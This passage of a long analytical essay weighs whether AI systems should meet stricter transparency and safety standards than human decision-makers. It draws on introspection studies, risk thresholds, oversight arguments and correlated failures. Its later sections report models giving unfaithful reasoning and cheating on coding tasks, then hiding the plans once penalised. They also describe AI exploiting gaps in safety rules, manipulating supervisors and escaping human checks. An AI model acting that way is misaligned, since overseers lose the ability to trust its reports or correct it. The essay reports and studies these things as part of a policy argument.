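Some of those denials may have been true, since some shoppers would have picked the right-most pair by chance, but if all of them were true, there would have been no preference for the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists later studies in which people favoured the middle item instead. But the finding about self-reports depends only on shoppers having been influenced by something they did not notice.

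Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who explain a choice consult a theory about what usually causes such choices. *The limits of introspection* quotes their prediction that these reports will be accurate when the real influence is easy to notice and is a plausible cause of the response. A judge who says that a long criminal record led to a longer sentence is therefore probably right, but would be unlikely to notice any effect of the defendant's haircut. The experiments show that people miss the kind of influence that a defendant might want to challenge, though they do not show that people are usually wrong about their reasons.

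In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants often failed to notice the switch and explained a choice they had never made. The researchers found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between these explanations and explanations of real choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards confirmed that participants had missed the switch and were not just too embarrassed to mention it.

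Members of the same group then tried the trick on supermarket customers tasting jam and smelling tea. The customers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit, customers noticed no more than half the time. In a third study, people rated their agreement with ethical statements, and the researchers secretly reversed some before reading them back. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one of two altered statements as their own view.

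Participants in these studies had little at stake and little time to think, unlike a judge deciding a sentence. Zerilli and colleagues therefore look for evidence closer to official decisions. They cite a review of legal psychology that found prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors to a similar degree. They also quote a researcher who says a well-dressed loan applicant has a better chance than a dishevelled one, because human credit checkers rely heavily on the first few seconds. They note that a judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to support it.

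A stated reason can justify a decision without having caused it. An appeal court can decide whether a precedent supports a ruling without knowing whether the precedent or the judge's sympathy came first. This helps Zerilli's side, because an AI system could also give reasons that others can check on their merits. But it doesn't help someone who suspects discrimination, because a good reason may conceal the real one.

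Sandis (2015) argues in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* that psychologists confuse the considerations people act on with the other forces that move them. A shopper who says she chose a pair of stockings for their softness may be reporting her reason correctly, without knowing that their position made them seem softer. On this account, people report their reasons more accurately than the experiments suggest, but the hidden influence is no easier to detect.

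Zerilli and colleagues also consider whether committees solve the problem, since members have to justify themselves to one another. They answer with a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, in which people in a photocopier queue were more willing to let someone push in if they gave a reason, even the empty reason "because I have to make copies". But when the person wanted to copy 20 pages instead of five, the empty reason worked no better than giving none. People apparently listen more carefully when a request would inconvenience them more, which gives some support to the idea that committees help.

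### Why other people seem easier to understand

People still ask for less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), think this is partly because people overestimate how well they understand others. In each of three experiments, about 400 people recruited online rated how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm makes a certain decision, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of them first had to explain the process in detail, which is a good way to find out how little one knows about it.

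| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing a defendant's risk | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Among people who had to explain first, the judge's lead over the algorithm was 0.19 points instead of 1.39, and the radiologist's was 0.33 instead of 1.52. The recruiter's lead was still 0.80, perhaps because many people have been through job interviews and know something about recruiters.

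Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person makes it the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that people find it very difficult. Among those told it was easy, having to explain how the decision is made lowered confidence in their understanding by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was difficult, the drops were 0.48 and 0.91, a difference that was not statistically significant. People's sense of how they would decide also correlated more closely with their sense of how a judge would (0.76) than with their sense of how an algorithm would (0.48).

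In a further experiment, some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist. This reduced the drop in their confidence from 1.06 points to 0.36. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm had no significant effect on the equivalent drop.

People probably do trust human judgement partly because of an illusion that they understand it. But the table also shows that confidence in understanding the algorithm fell once people tried to explain it, so participants overestimated their understanding of both, though more so of the human. This is at least as good a reason to scrutinise judges more closely as to scrutinise algorithms less. Feeling that you understand someone is also different from being able to predict what they will do. A defence lawyer may be unable to describe how a judge's mind works and still know well what sentence she gives for burglary.

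### Hill's reply: stable, uniform and safe

Hill's reply depends on this kind of predictability. He is willing to accept that AI is as transparent as people, but he thinks what matters is how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are. Two decision-makers can be equally opaque even if one is much more likely to do something terrible. Human thought processes evolved slowly in similar environments and are fairly uniform across people, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals.

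Hill's extreme case is an AI that fulfills its instructions in some strange way and turns the universe into paper clips. He takes this scenario from people who regard AI as a threat to human survival, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. No human official would choose to do that, however obscure their motives. Hill adds that if a new kind of human changed as fast as AI and might care as little about other people, nobody should trust those humans with decisions either. He therefore applies the same standard to humans and AI, which directly answers the charge of inconsistency.

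Zerilli's side can object that Hill assumes the disputed danger is real. He supports this assumption by citing people who fear such an outcome, and he allows that they may be mistaken. If they are, he loses his most dramatic reason for treating AI differently. Hill can fairly reply that his opponents assume the opposite. They compare how well people and machines explain themselves, which cannot reassure someone who thinks the machine's hidden processes are dangerous. His argument succeeds as a criticism of their reasoning, but his conclusion that AI in general should meet a higher standard of transparency needs evidence about the systems themselves.

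Hill also gives a more modest example, discrimination. He expects people to be racist in familiar ways and fears that AI will invent new ones and hide them. In 2016 a New Zealand passport system rejected an Asian man's photograph because it classified his open eyes as closed. A prejudiced clerk might have treated him badly in other ways, but would have seen that his eyes were open. Zerilli and colleagues attribute errors of this kind to training data with too few Asian faces, and think developers can correct the data more easily than anyone can correct a clerk's prejudice. Both points seem right. The system's mistake was unfamiliar, as Hill would expect, but it was also conspicuous. We can't tell from either side's example how common inconspicuous mistakes are.

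Human minds are not as uniform or as safe as Hill suggests, as the Germanwings crash showed. But Hill's argument requires only a difference of degree, which can be supported without the paper-clip example. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors usually do not, because the risk of error has fallen and their time has become more valuable. Hospitals could likewise ask for more explanation from a new AI system, whose judgement they do not yet know, without assuming that it is dangerous.

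But Hill's reply also weakens the demand for explanations. If the aim is to show that a system's hidden processes are stable and safe, an explanation is only one way to do it. Hill suggests that the relevant difference between people and AI might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and long observation had shown it to be as predictable. His concern is reliability and control rather than opacity itself, so developers could in principle satisfy him with evidence other than an explanation.

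### Explaining a crash and explaining a refusal

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that some decisions do need an explanation of how the system works. Their example is the crash of Lion Air flight 610 in 2018, which killed 189 people. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 Max, had a system that automatically adjusted its angle. A faulty sensor gave the wrong angle, so the system pushed the nose down. An engineer most needs to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it is accurate in Dennett's sense but leaves this out.

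Günther and Kasirzadeh then argue that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably achievable. Engineers can often describe and change an algorithm's design, while neuroscientists cannot do the same for a judge's brain, so the same principle requires more transparency from the algorithm. They add that people bear more responsibility for the design of their machines than for the design of other people. This is a good defence against the charge of inconsistency because it explains the unequal demands by differences in how hard transparency is to achieve. A tax office might likewise ask a bank for detailed records that it would not expect from a street trader.

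The Boeing example is less helpful for deep learning. Engineers wrote the rules that the aircraft's system followed, so an investigator with the right documents could find the fault. A trained neural network has no equivalent document, only weights that its developers mostly cannot interpret.

Zerilli and colleagues could also answer that different people need different explanations. An investigator needs to know about the sensor, but that doesn't mean a loan applicant needs to know about the network. Investigators also look beyond stated reasons when they study human failures, as the Germanwings inquiry showed. A regulator could, without contradiction, require design information for its own engineers and a short, practical explanation for the public.

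Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument concerns systems to which nobody can attribute ordinary reasons. They imagine a network that recognises dogs from 1,200 input values, each representing the colour of a pixel. One of its decisive features might be the seventh power of one value, divided by the cube of a second and multiplied by a third and by the cube root of a fourth. This feature doesn't correspond to any belief like "dogs have four legs". For Dennett, we can attribute beliefs to a system only when doing so helps to predict what it will do, and here there is no belief to attribute. A second program might give a readable approximation of what the network was doing, but nobody could confirm that the two matched.

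This is a serious problem for the insurer's type of explanation, because night driving means something to the driver but the colour of one pixel means nothing to anyone. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people must then fall back on explanations of the network's design, which for a large network may be just as hard to understand. Their argument could also support a simpler conclusion than a double standard. If a network's decisions cannot be explained even by the ordinary reasons that a human official gives, the network fails the human standard. A parole board that refused to use it for that reason would be treating people and machines alike.

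### Reasons as commitments

Uwe Peters, another philosopher, challenges the first premise, that AI is at least as transparent as people. He argues that people who give a reason for a decision may then start to act on it. Suppose a manager says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience. She may be wrong about what influenced her, but she has now committed herself to that standard. If she soon favours someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she starts to decide by experience, so the reason she gave becomes true of her later decisions even if it was false of the first. Philosophers call this mindshaping.

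Later choice-blindness experiments support him. When researchers showed people the same pairs of faces again, they tended to choose the face they had mistakenly defended over the one they originally preferred. In another study, people received false feedback about their opinion of a policy. The change in their attitudes was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the opinion they did not hold. Similarly, the psychologist Fiery Cushman writes in *Rationalization is rational* that people invent the beliefs and desires that would have made an action sensible, and often go on to adopt them.

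Peters contrasts this with AI systems in which one program makes the decision and a separate program explains it. Suppose the first program gives a prisoner a high risk score because of ethnicity, but the second attributes the score to age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The second program has no influence on the first, so its explanation will stay false until a programmer notices.

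Peters also defends the intuitions of experts. A doctor who can no longer say why a patient looks seriously ill may have learned the signs from teachers who could explain them, then practised until the judgement became automatic. Peters thinks such a hunch deserves more trust than an equally opaque output from a machine that found its own correlations. He concedes that people absorb prejudices in the same way.

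Mindshaping makes a person's future decisions easier to predict, but it doesn't help a candidate whom the manager has already rejected for a reason other than the one given. Peters also infers that people mostly live up to their stated reasons, because accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare. This is weak evidence, because a rejected candidate normally sees only her own case, and a manager could apply the experience rule to some groups and not others for years before anyone compared the files. Peters claims only that human explanations are sometimes more transparent than those of AI, and he knew of no study that had compared how well the two predict later decisions. Zerilli and colleagues could accept this and still maintain that humans and AI are about equally transparent on average.

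Another defence of the higher standard rests on what a decision-maker owes the person affected. A prisoner seeking parole arguably has a right to due consideration, which means that whoever decides should give the relevant facts proper weight. A parole board that tossed a coin would violate this right even if the prisoner went free. The duty would be the same for people and machines, but it may be harder to tell whether an opaque machine has fulfilled it. This argument is persuasive to the extent that officials do read the file and think about it. If a judge's decision depended on newspaper coverage, or a lender's on whether the applicant had shaved, the person affected did not receive due consideration from a human either, and probably never found out.

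### When the machine explains itself

Many of today's leading AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so Peters's picture of a separate explaining program does not fit them. The chain of thought can affect the answer because the model takes in what it has already written as it produces each new word, so it is more like a person thinking aloud than a person making excuses afterwards. But it may still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what actually produced the answer.

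Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this in 2025 with a method much like the stocking study. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. In most cases where the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning did not mention it. Another Anthropic team traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it gave a standard explanation that did not match what it had done.

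Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. Some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing down intermediate steps, so the text has to contain some of the reasoning the model uses. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that they could catch models cheating on programming tasks by reading their reasoning, because the models often stated their plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised models for writing such plans, the models learned to leave them out and often kept cheating. A developer who trains a model to produce reassuring explanations may therefore lose the ability to detect misconduct.

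This evidence can also get worse from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a problem in its own product. The statement supports Hill's point about stability. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 findings probably still apply to shoppers today, but a finding about how openly one AI model reasons may not apply to its successor a year later.

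For now, an AI's account of its own decision is generally weaker evidence than a competent person's, because listeners know much more about how human explanations go wrong and because a person who gives a reason can expect others to hold them to it. Researchers have not shown that people are right more often, since the hint experiments and the stocking study set different tasks and their rates are not comparable. Zerilli and colleagues have a strong case against demanding a full account of a network's workings before anyone may use it, but a much weaker one for accepting the reasons it offers as people accept a colleague's. A bank that wants to know whether an applicant's postcode led to a refusal should, when it can, change the postcode and run the application again rather than rely on the model's answer.

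## Does greater capability justify a stricter standard?

A bank can change the postcode on an application and run it through its model again because its staff know what a fair decision looks like and the model can't stop them. Many people who want guarantees from AI developers are thinking of later systems that could outwit the staff. They give two reasons for a stricter standard, often without separating them. The first is that a more capable system could do more damage, and people should tolerate a terrible outcome only if it is very unlikely. The second is that people can license, supervise and restrain one another because they are about equally able, but a system far more capable than its overseers might escape all of these checks.

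AI differs from people in the loss of outside checks rather than in the severity of the harm it could cause, since a president with nuclear weapons could also cause a catastrophe. If the argument is right, it refutes premise 3 of the objection, the claim that AI systems do not differ from people in any way that affects whether a guarantee is necessary.

### Worse outcomes, lower odds

The worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) calls this principle obvious but thinks well-qualified people forget it when they discuss AI. He borrows an illustration from fellow philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack cases so as not to miss a real one. A criminal court lets some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent. Both accept more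 of one kind of error to avoid a worse kind. Price concludes that someone who dismisses a warning of extinction carries a heavier burden of proof than someone who gives it.

Stuart Russell has tried to quantify the principle. In Whitworth's December 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he said that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

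That multiple does not follow from the figures around it. The same interview quotes heads of AI companies who put the chance of catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. As yearly risks, these would be at least ten million times Russell's limit, whereas his multiple would fit a yearly risk of one in 1,000. The mismatch arises partly because the company heads gave no time period, while the nuclear limit is annual. Russell's figures also vary. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him at the summit, two months after the interview, saying that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". A column by the journalist Tanit Koch gives the tolerable risk of a meltdown as one in a million. The multiples are best read as rhetoric, but his limit is a serious proposal and is more lenient than it sounds.

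Russell puts Chernobyl's death toll at around 4,000, as Gilman reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*. Extinction would kill two million times as many people. If the tolerable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, a limit of one in ten million for a meltdown on that scale would become one in 20 trillion for extinction, but Russell asks only for a limit 10 to 100 times stricter than the nuclear one.

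### From fifty deaths to eight billion

Safety regulators have a standard chart, the FN-curve, for relating the size of an accident to how often they will tolerate it. It shows how frequently (F) a site might have an accident that kills at least N people, usually on axes that go up in multiples of ten. A chemical plant's curve slopes downwards because large accidents are rarer than small ones. The regulator draws a limit on the same chart, and the plant fails if its curve rises above the limit anywhere. If the limit falls tenfold in frequency for every tenfold rise in deaths, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as ten that kill 100 each. With a steeper limit, the single large accident counts as worse. The consultancy TÜV Rheinland notes in *Societal risk criteria* that regulators' limits vary widely.

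Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set one such limit in 2001. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* classes an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if analysts expect it more often than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged that it was just tolerable after improvements.

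Suppose the tolerable frequency keeps falling in proportion to the number of deaths. Eight billion is 160 million times 50, so the limit for an accident that kills everyone would be

1/5,000 ÷ 160,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹² per year,

or 1.25 in a trillion. If the frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths, the limit would be about 8 × 10⁻²¹.

The physicist Adrian Kent made a similar calculation about particle colliders in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Some people had worried that a new collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the Earth into strange matter. Kent started from a British rule on radioactive waste, which in effect forbids a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. He scaled this to the world's population and got a limit of about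 10⁻¹⁵ per year. The limit fell to 10⁻²² when he also counted the people who would never be born.

| Basis of the limit | Highest tolerable chance per year of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| Russell, from a nuclear meltdown | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |
| HSE's criterion, scaled in proportion to deaths | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |
| Kent, from a rule on radioactive waste | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Kent, counting future generations | 10⁻²² |

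The least strict of these limits is a hundred trillion times as high as the strictest. Severity is a good reason to want a very low probability, but a regulator cannot work out from severity how low it should be.

HSE would not endorse this use of its criterion. It warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. Extending it from a factory to human extinction is a much larger step. After an accident that kills 50 people, unlike after extinction, survivors can hold an inquiry, pay compensation and change the rules, and the ministers who accepted the risk at Canvey Island could rely on that. HSE also recognises that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept however unlikely they are, and on that view extinction does not belong on the chart.

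### Why nobody could verify such a limit

A developer could not show by testing that a system met a risk limit of one in a trillion, because that would take far more trials than anyone could run. The alternative is to calculate the risk from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if we assume the argument behind it is sound. The result is suspect if the argument is more likely to contain a mistake than the disaster is to happen.

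Suppose a safety case puts the risk at one in a trillion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is seriously flawed, in which case the true risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a million times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Reducing it substantially would require better reasons to trust the argument, since more precise calculation within the safety case would barely change it.

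Experts have often quoted figures that could not withstand this kind of scrutiny. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth with a black hole. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in one space shuttle launch in 100,000. After the *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked the agency's engineers for their estimates, which were nearer one in 100. Kent writes that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have called off the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe, such as setting fire to the atmosphere, had been above three in a million. The physicists' analysis contained no such estimate, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton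 had made the number up.

This history gives the objection some support, since governments went ahead with the bomb and the collider without a justified bound anywhere near 10⁻¹². But physicists had strong theoretical grounds for thinking those disasters impossible, and Kent does not dispute those grounds. AI developers have no comparable theory of what their systems will do. The collider episode also shows how badly experts can misjudge severity. The team that reviewed Brookhaven's safety at first said that risk bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and removed the remark after Kent criticised it.

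Anyone who accepts the severity argument also has to apply it to people. Nobody has shown that the yearly chance of a president starting a nuclear war is below one in a million, let alone one in a trillion. A consistent supporter would therefore want tighter control of nuclear weapons as well as of AI. This answers the double-standard objection by rejecting premise 2, that societies are right to trust such people without a guarantee.

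### Can a tiny risk forbid anything?

If even a tiny chance of a large enough disaster is unacceptable, someone could block almost any project by describing such a disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. The victim doubts him, but however small the chance that the mugger is honest, he can name a reward big enough to outweigh it.

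Kent considered a version of this objection, that limits like his would stop many human activities besides colliders. He thought that scientists could often reduce the risk from a specific mechanism by many orders of magnitude if they tried, and that a policy would have to change if it proved impossible to apply consistently. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much reduction is enough. His more persuasive point was that an experiment also has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives. The same is true of AI, which might one day help stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill nearly everyone. When probabilities are that small, it is hard to know whether caution even makes people safer.

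Price and others reply that the risk from AI is not tiny. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction-level harm. "Probabilities of 5% are not Pascal's wager territory," he writes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and 99.99 per cent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun considers any figure a wild guess, but he thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

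These numbers are opinions about different outcomes. Some cover only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, but a 46 per cent chance that humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future by then, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Bengio concedes that nobody has a quantitative model of the risk and that surveys alone are not enough to drive policy. The data scientist Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the latest warnings come as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public. Russell doubts that the warnings are just advertising. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence,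 Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says that Sam Altman was warning of extinction before OpenAI existed.

If the estimates are roughly right, though, the case for strict regulation doesn't need the severity argument. HSE has a separate limit of one death in 10,000 per year on the risk that an industry may impose on any one member of the public for the wider good, however many others are exposed. Extinction would kill everyone, so its probability is also each person's risk of dying from it. Spread evenly over a century, the survey's 5 per cent comes to about one in 2,000 per year, or five times HSE's limit. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) reports an estimate of more than 10 per cent within ten years, from a safety researcher who was leaving Anthropic, which is about 100 times the limit.

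Anyone who thinks AI poses a risk of more than about 1 per cent over a century can ask for it to meet the rule that already protects people living near a chemical works, without applying a double standard. Those who think the risk is lower need a further reason for a stricter limit, such as the loss of all future generations.

The objector can answer that AI also saves lives. HSE puts the background risk of death at about one in 100 per year, averaged over a lifetime. If AI cured enough diseases to reduce that by a tenth, each person's annual risk would fall by one in 1,000, twice the increase implied by the survey's estimate. HSE applies this reasoning to electricity, which kills some people every year and saves many more. But electricity's risk to each person is only about one in a million. HSE rules out an activity whose risk is above the upper limit, whatever its benefits, unless there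 are exceptional reasons to keep it. The trade-off also treats extinction as eight billion separate deaths, an assumption Kent disputes in the calculation about future generations.

### Examiners weaker than the candidate

The argument from the loss of outside checks doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks extinction is. Russell traces it to Alan Turing, who said in a 1951 lecture that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In Russell's reconstruction, humans have power over the world because of their intelligence, so a more intelligent system would have more power than they do. The objectors point out that this reasoning skips steps, but it is easy to see how each of the ordinary checks on people would weaken.

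An examiner can license a pilot because he also flies, so he knows which emergencies to stage in the simulator and what a good recovery looks like. Examiners can't test for a kind of failure they can't imagine. Russell compares people who try to foresee the dangers of superintelligent AI to chimpanzees, who can't understand how humans might wipe them out because they don't know what a nuclear weapon is.

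Supervision has a similar weakness, because a supervisor has to recognise a wrong act to stop it. Bengio describes how supervision could fail when the supervisor knows much less than the system. People give an AI system a goal and safety rules written in ordinary language, which are bound to be incomplete. If the system can't easily reach the goal under every reading of the rules, it may search for a reading that permits what they were meant to forbid, much as company lawyers look for gaps in tax law. Legislators close such gaps after lawyers find them, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do so with a system cleverer than the best legal team.

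Force is the last resort, and it works among people because no individual is stronger than everyone else combined. A soldier who mutinies, for example, has to face other soldiers. Bengio argues that deals between people or countries hold only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other. He also suggests that armies have rarely used biological weapons because a disease might spread to their own side, a risk that would not deter an AI system. The AI would then lack a reason most pilots have to be careful, which is that they share their passengers' fate.

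Yet people often judge others who are far better than they are at something, and checking a result is often easier than producing it. A poor chess player can see who won the game. A hospital board with no surgeons on it can compare death rates and ask surgeons from another hospital for advice. Such oversight works well when the results are visible and a failure is survivable. It would not work for an AI system whose first serious failure might not be survivable. Only other AI systems would also be capable enough to fill the role of the outside surgeons.

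Russell's own proposals rely on the fact that a proof can be easier to check than to find. In his 2024 talk he described chips that would run a program only if it came with a proof of its safety. Finding the proof might take great ingenuity, but a simple mechanism could check it step by step. He also suggested confining powerful AI to choosing the next valid step in a mathematical argument, so that its conclusions would follow from what people had told it.

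This is probably the best explanation of why someone might ask an AI developer, but not a pilot, for a guarantee. A proof is one of the few kinds of evidence that a weak examiner can check without trusting a strong candidate. But as Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out, a proof applies only to a model of the world, and Bengio adds that people do not know how to fully specify what they want to forbid. A guarantee could therefore replace some of the lost checks, but not all of them.

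### What AI systems can do in 2026

The argument applies only to systems that are more capable than their overseers in ways that would help them escape control. Computers have been better than people at chess for decades without becoming harder to switch off. The abilities that matter more are breaking into computers, persuading people, and planning and carrying out long projects without being caught.

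AI systems are already very good at hacking. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but did not release it publicly because of its hacking skill. According to an opinion piece in The Spectator Australia, the model could find and exploit critical weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, including some that human reviewers had missed for decades. The piece adds that Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos substantially more capable at attacking computers than any model it had tested before. That comparison with earlier models does not show how Mythos would fare against the best human hackers, but its discovery of weaknesses that reviewers had missed suggests that it had overtaken people in part of the job.

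Persuasion matters because an AI system could try to manipulate its human supervisors. Bengio cites a study from the Swiss university EPFL in which GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, was more persuasive than ordinary people when it had personal information about the other person. He worries about what such a system could do after further training on millions of conversations. The result weakens the assumption that a human supervisor would win an argument with an AI. It does not show that an AI could persuade a trained guard to let it out of a secure laboratory, since people in a study are probably easier to persuade.

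AI's limits have been clearer in reasoning and planning, which long projects depend on. When GPT-4 was among the leading systems, Bengio agreed that chatbots did not reason and plan as well as people and often behaved inconsistently. He thought closing such gaps might take new breakthroughs. His assessment is too old to show what the systems of 2026 can do. After talking to Russell in 2026, Gilman wrote that an AI would still need human help to engineer a dangerous pathogen, but that it would not need that help for long.

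Russell also thinks present systems are poor at avoiding detection. In *TI pioneer*, a 2026 interview for the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he compares AI agents that have stolen information to children breaking into a bank, though he thinks it is only a matter of time before they learn to hide their tracks. His evidence comes from agents that were caught, so it would not include any that hid their tracks successfully.

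### Ability and access

Intelligence alone does not give anyone power. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb understood it far better than the generals did, but the army kept the bombs. Benthall makes a related point with a formula from risk analysis, in which risk is the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. A system's ability mainly affects the hazard. People can reduce the other two factors without knowing anything about the system's aims, for example by keeping it away from power stations, bank accounts and laboratories that make DNA.

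Events in 2026 gave some support to this reply. Gilman reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5 three days after release, because the model had shown alarming skill at cyberattacks in testing. Officials lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. To impose them, officials needed only authority over the company that ran the model, not greater hacking skill than the model had. A large gap in ability therefore does not by itself remove every outside check.

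That check worked because the company obeyed and the model was on computers the company controlled. It would not work for a model whose developer had published the weights for anyone to copy. Russell told ERR that within a year such models could be so capable that publishing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people. He thinks nobody can stop software from spreading, so he wants manufacturers to build safety locks into the chips. Companies are also under commercial pressure to give AI assistants more access, because an assistant that cannot open a customer's email or spend her money is much less useful.

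An objector who relies on limited access is therefore now arguing that AI needs no guarantee of safety as long as it doesn't have the freedom of a surgeon or a minister. He has given up the claim that it should have that freedom without a guarantee. A financial regulator could apply his new rule by accepting ordinary test results for a system that suggests trades to a human dealer, and asking for much stronger evidence before the system may move the money itself.

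## What changes when one system does the work of many people?

If a regulator let an AI system move money by itself, one model might soon do so for most of a country's banks, replacing thousands of human dealers. Each running copy of a model is called an instance, and all instances of the same version have the same weights. Critics of the double-standard objection therefore think the model should meet a higher standard than any one dealer, even if it is no smarter than the dealers it replaces.

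### One doctor and a hundred million consultations

Suppose a doctor sees 5,000 patients a year and makes a serious mistake in one consultation in 10,000. She harms somebody about once every two years. An AI system with the same error rate that handles 100 million consultations a year makes 10,000 serious mistakes. That total would look terrible in a newspaper, even though 20,000 doctors with the same error rate and workload would make just as many mistakes between them. The system's total should be compared with theirs rather than with one doctor's.

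Total harm could still grow if people seek more consultations because they are cheap. The benefits would grow as well, so this is a weak reason for demanding a lower error rate.

Scale is a better reason for a more expensive examination. A medical board that licenses one bad doctor exposes 5,000 patients a year to her, while approving a bad AI system exposes 100 million. A country could therefore spend 20,000 times as much on examining the system as it spends on each doctor, at the same cost per patient. This would give every patient equal protection, even if the developer called it a double standard.

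Suppose that one in 1,000 of the candidates the board passes is unfit to practise. Among 20,000 doctors, about 20 are unfit, and they see 0.1 per cent of the patients. If the country instead relies on one AI system, and the board passes unfit systems at the same rate, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that every patient is treated by an unfit system. In both cases an average of 100,000 patients a year are treated by an unfit doctor or system, but with the single system either every patient is affected or none is.

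### Failures that come together

Correlated failures are failures that tend to occur together because they share a cause. Take a million instances, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. The average is 100 failures a day whether or not they tend to fail together, but correlation affects how far a particular day can depart from the average. If n instances each fail with probability p, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

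np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The part before the brackets is the variance when failures are independent. The part in brackets adds the effect of pairs failing together, since each instance can fail with any of the n − 1 others. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from the average, is the square root of the whole expression.

If failures are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is about 10, so nearly every day has between 70 and 130 failures. A correlation of 0.01 makes the term in brackets about 10,000 and raises the standard deviation to about 1,000.

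Even a correlation of 0.01 means that when one instance fails, the chance that any other given instance fails on the same day rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. A fault that causes no failures for 99 days and then makes 10,000 instances fail on the hundredth would produce almost exactly this correlation. A company with enough staff to fix 150 failures a day could easily handle independent failures, but with this fault its staff would have nothing to fix for 99 days and be overwhelmed on the hundredth.

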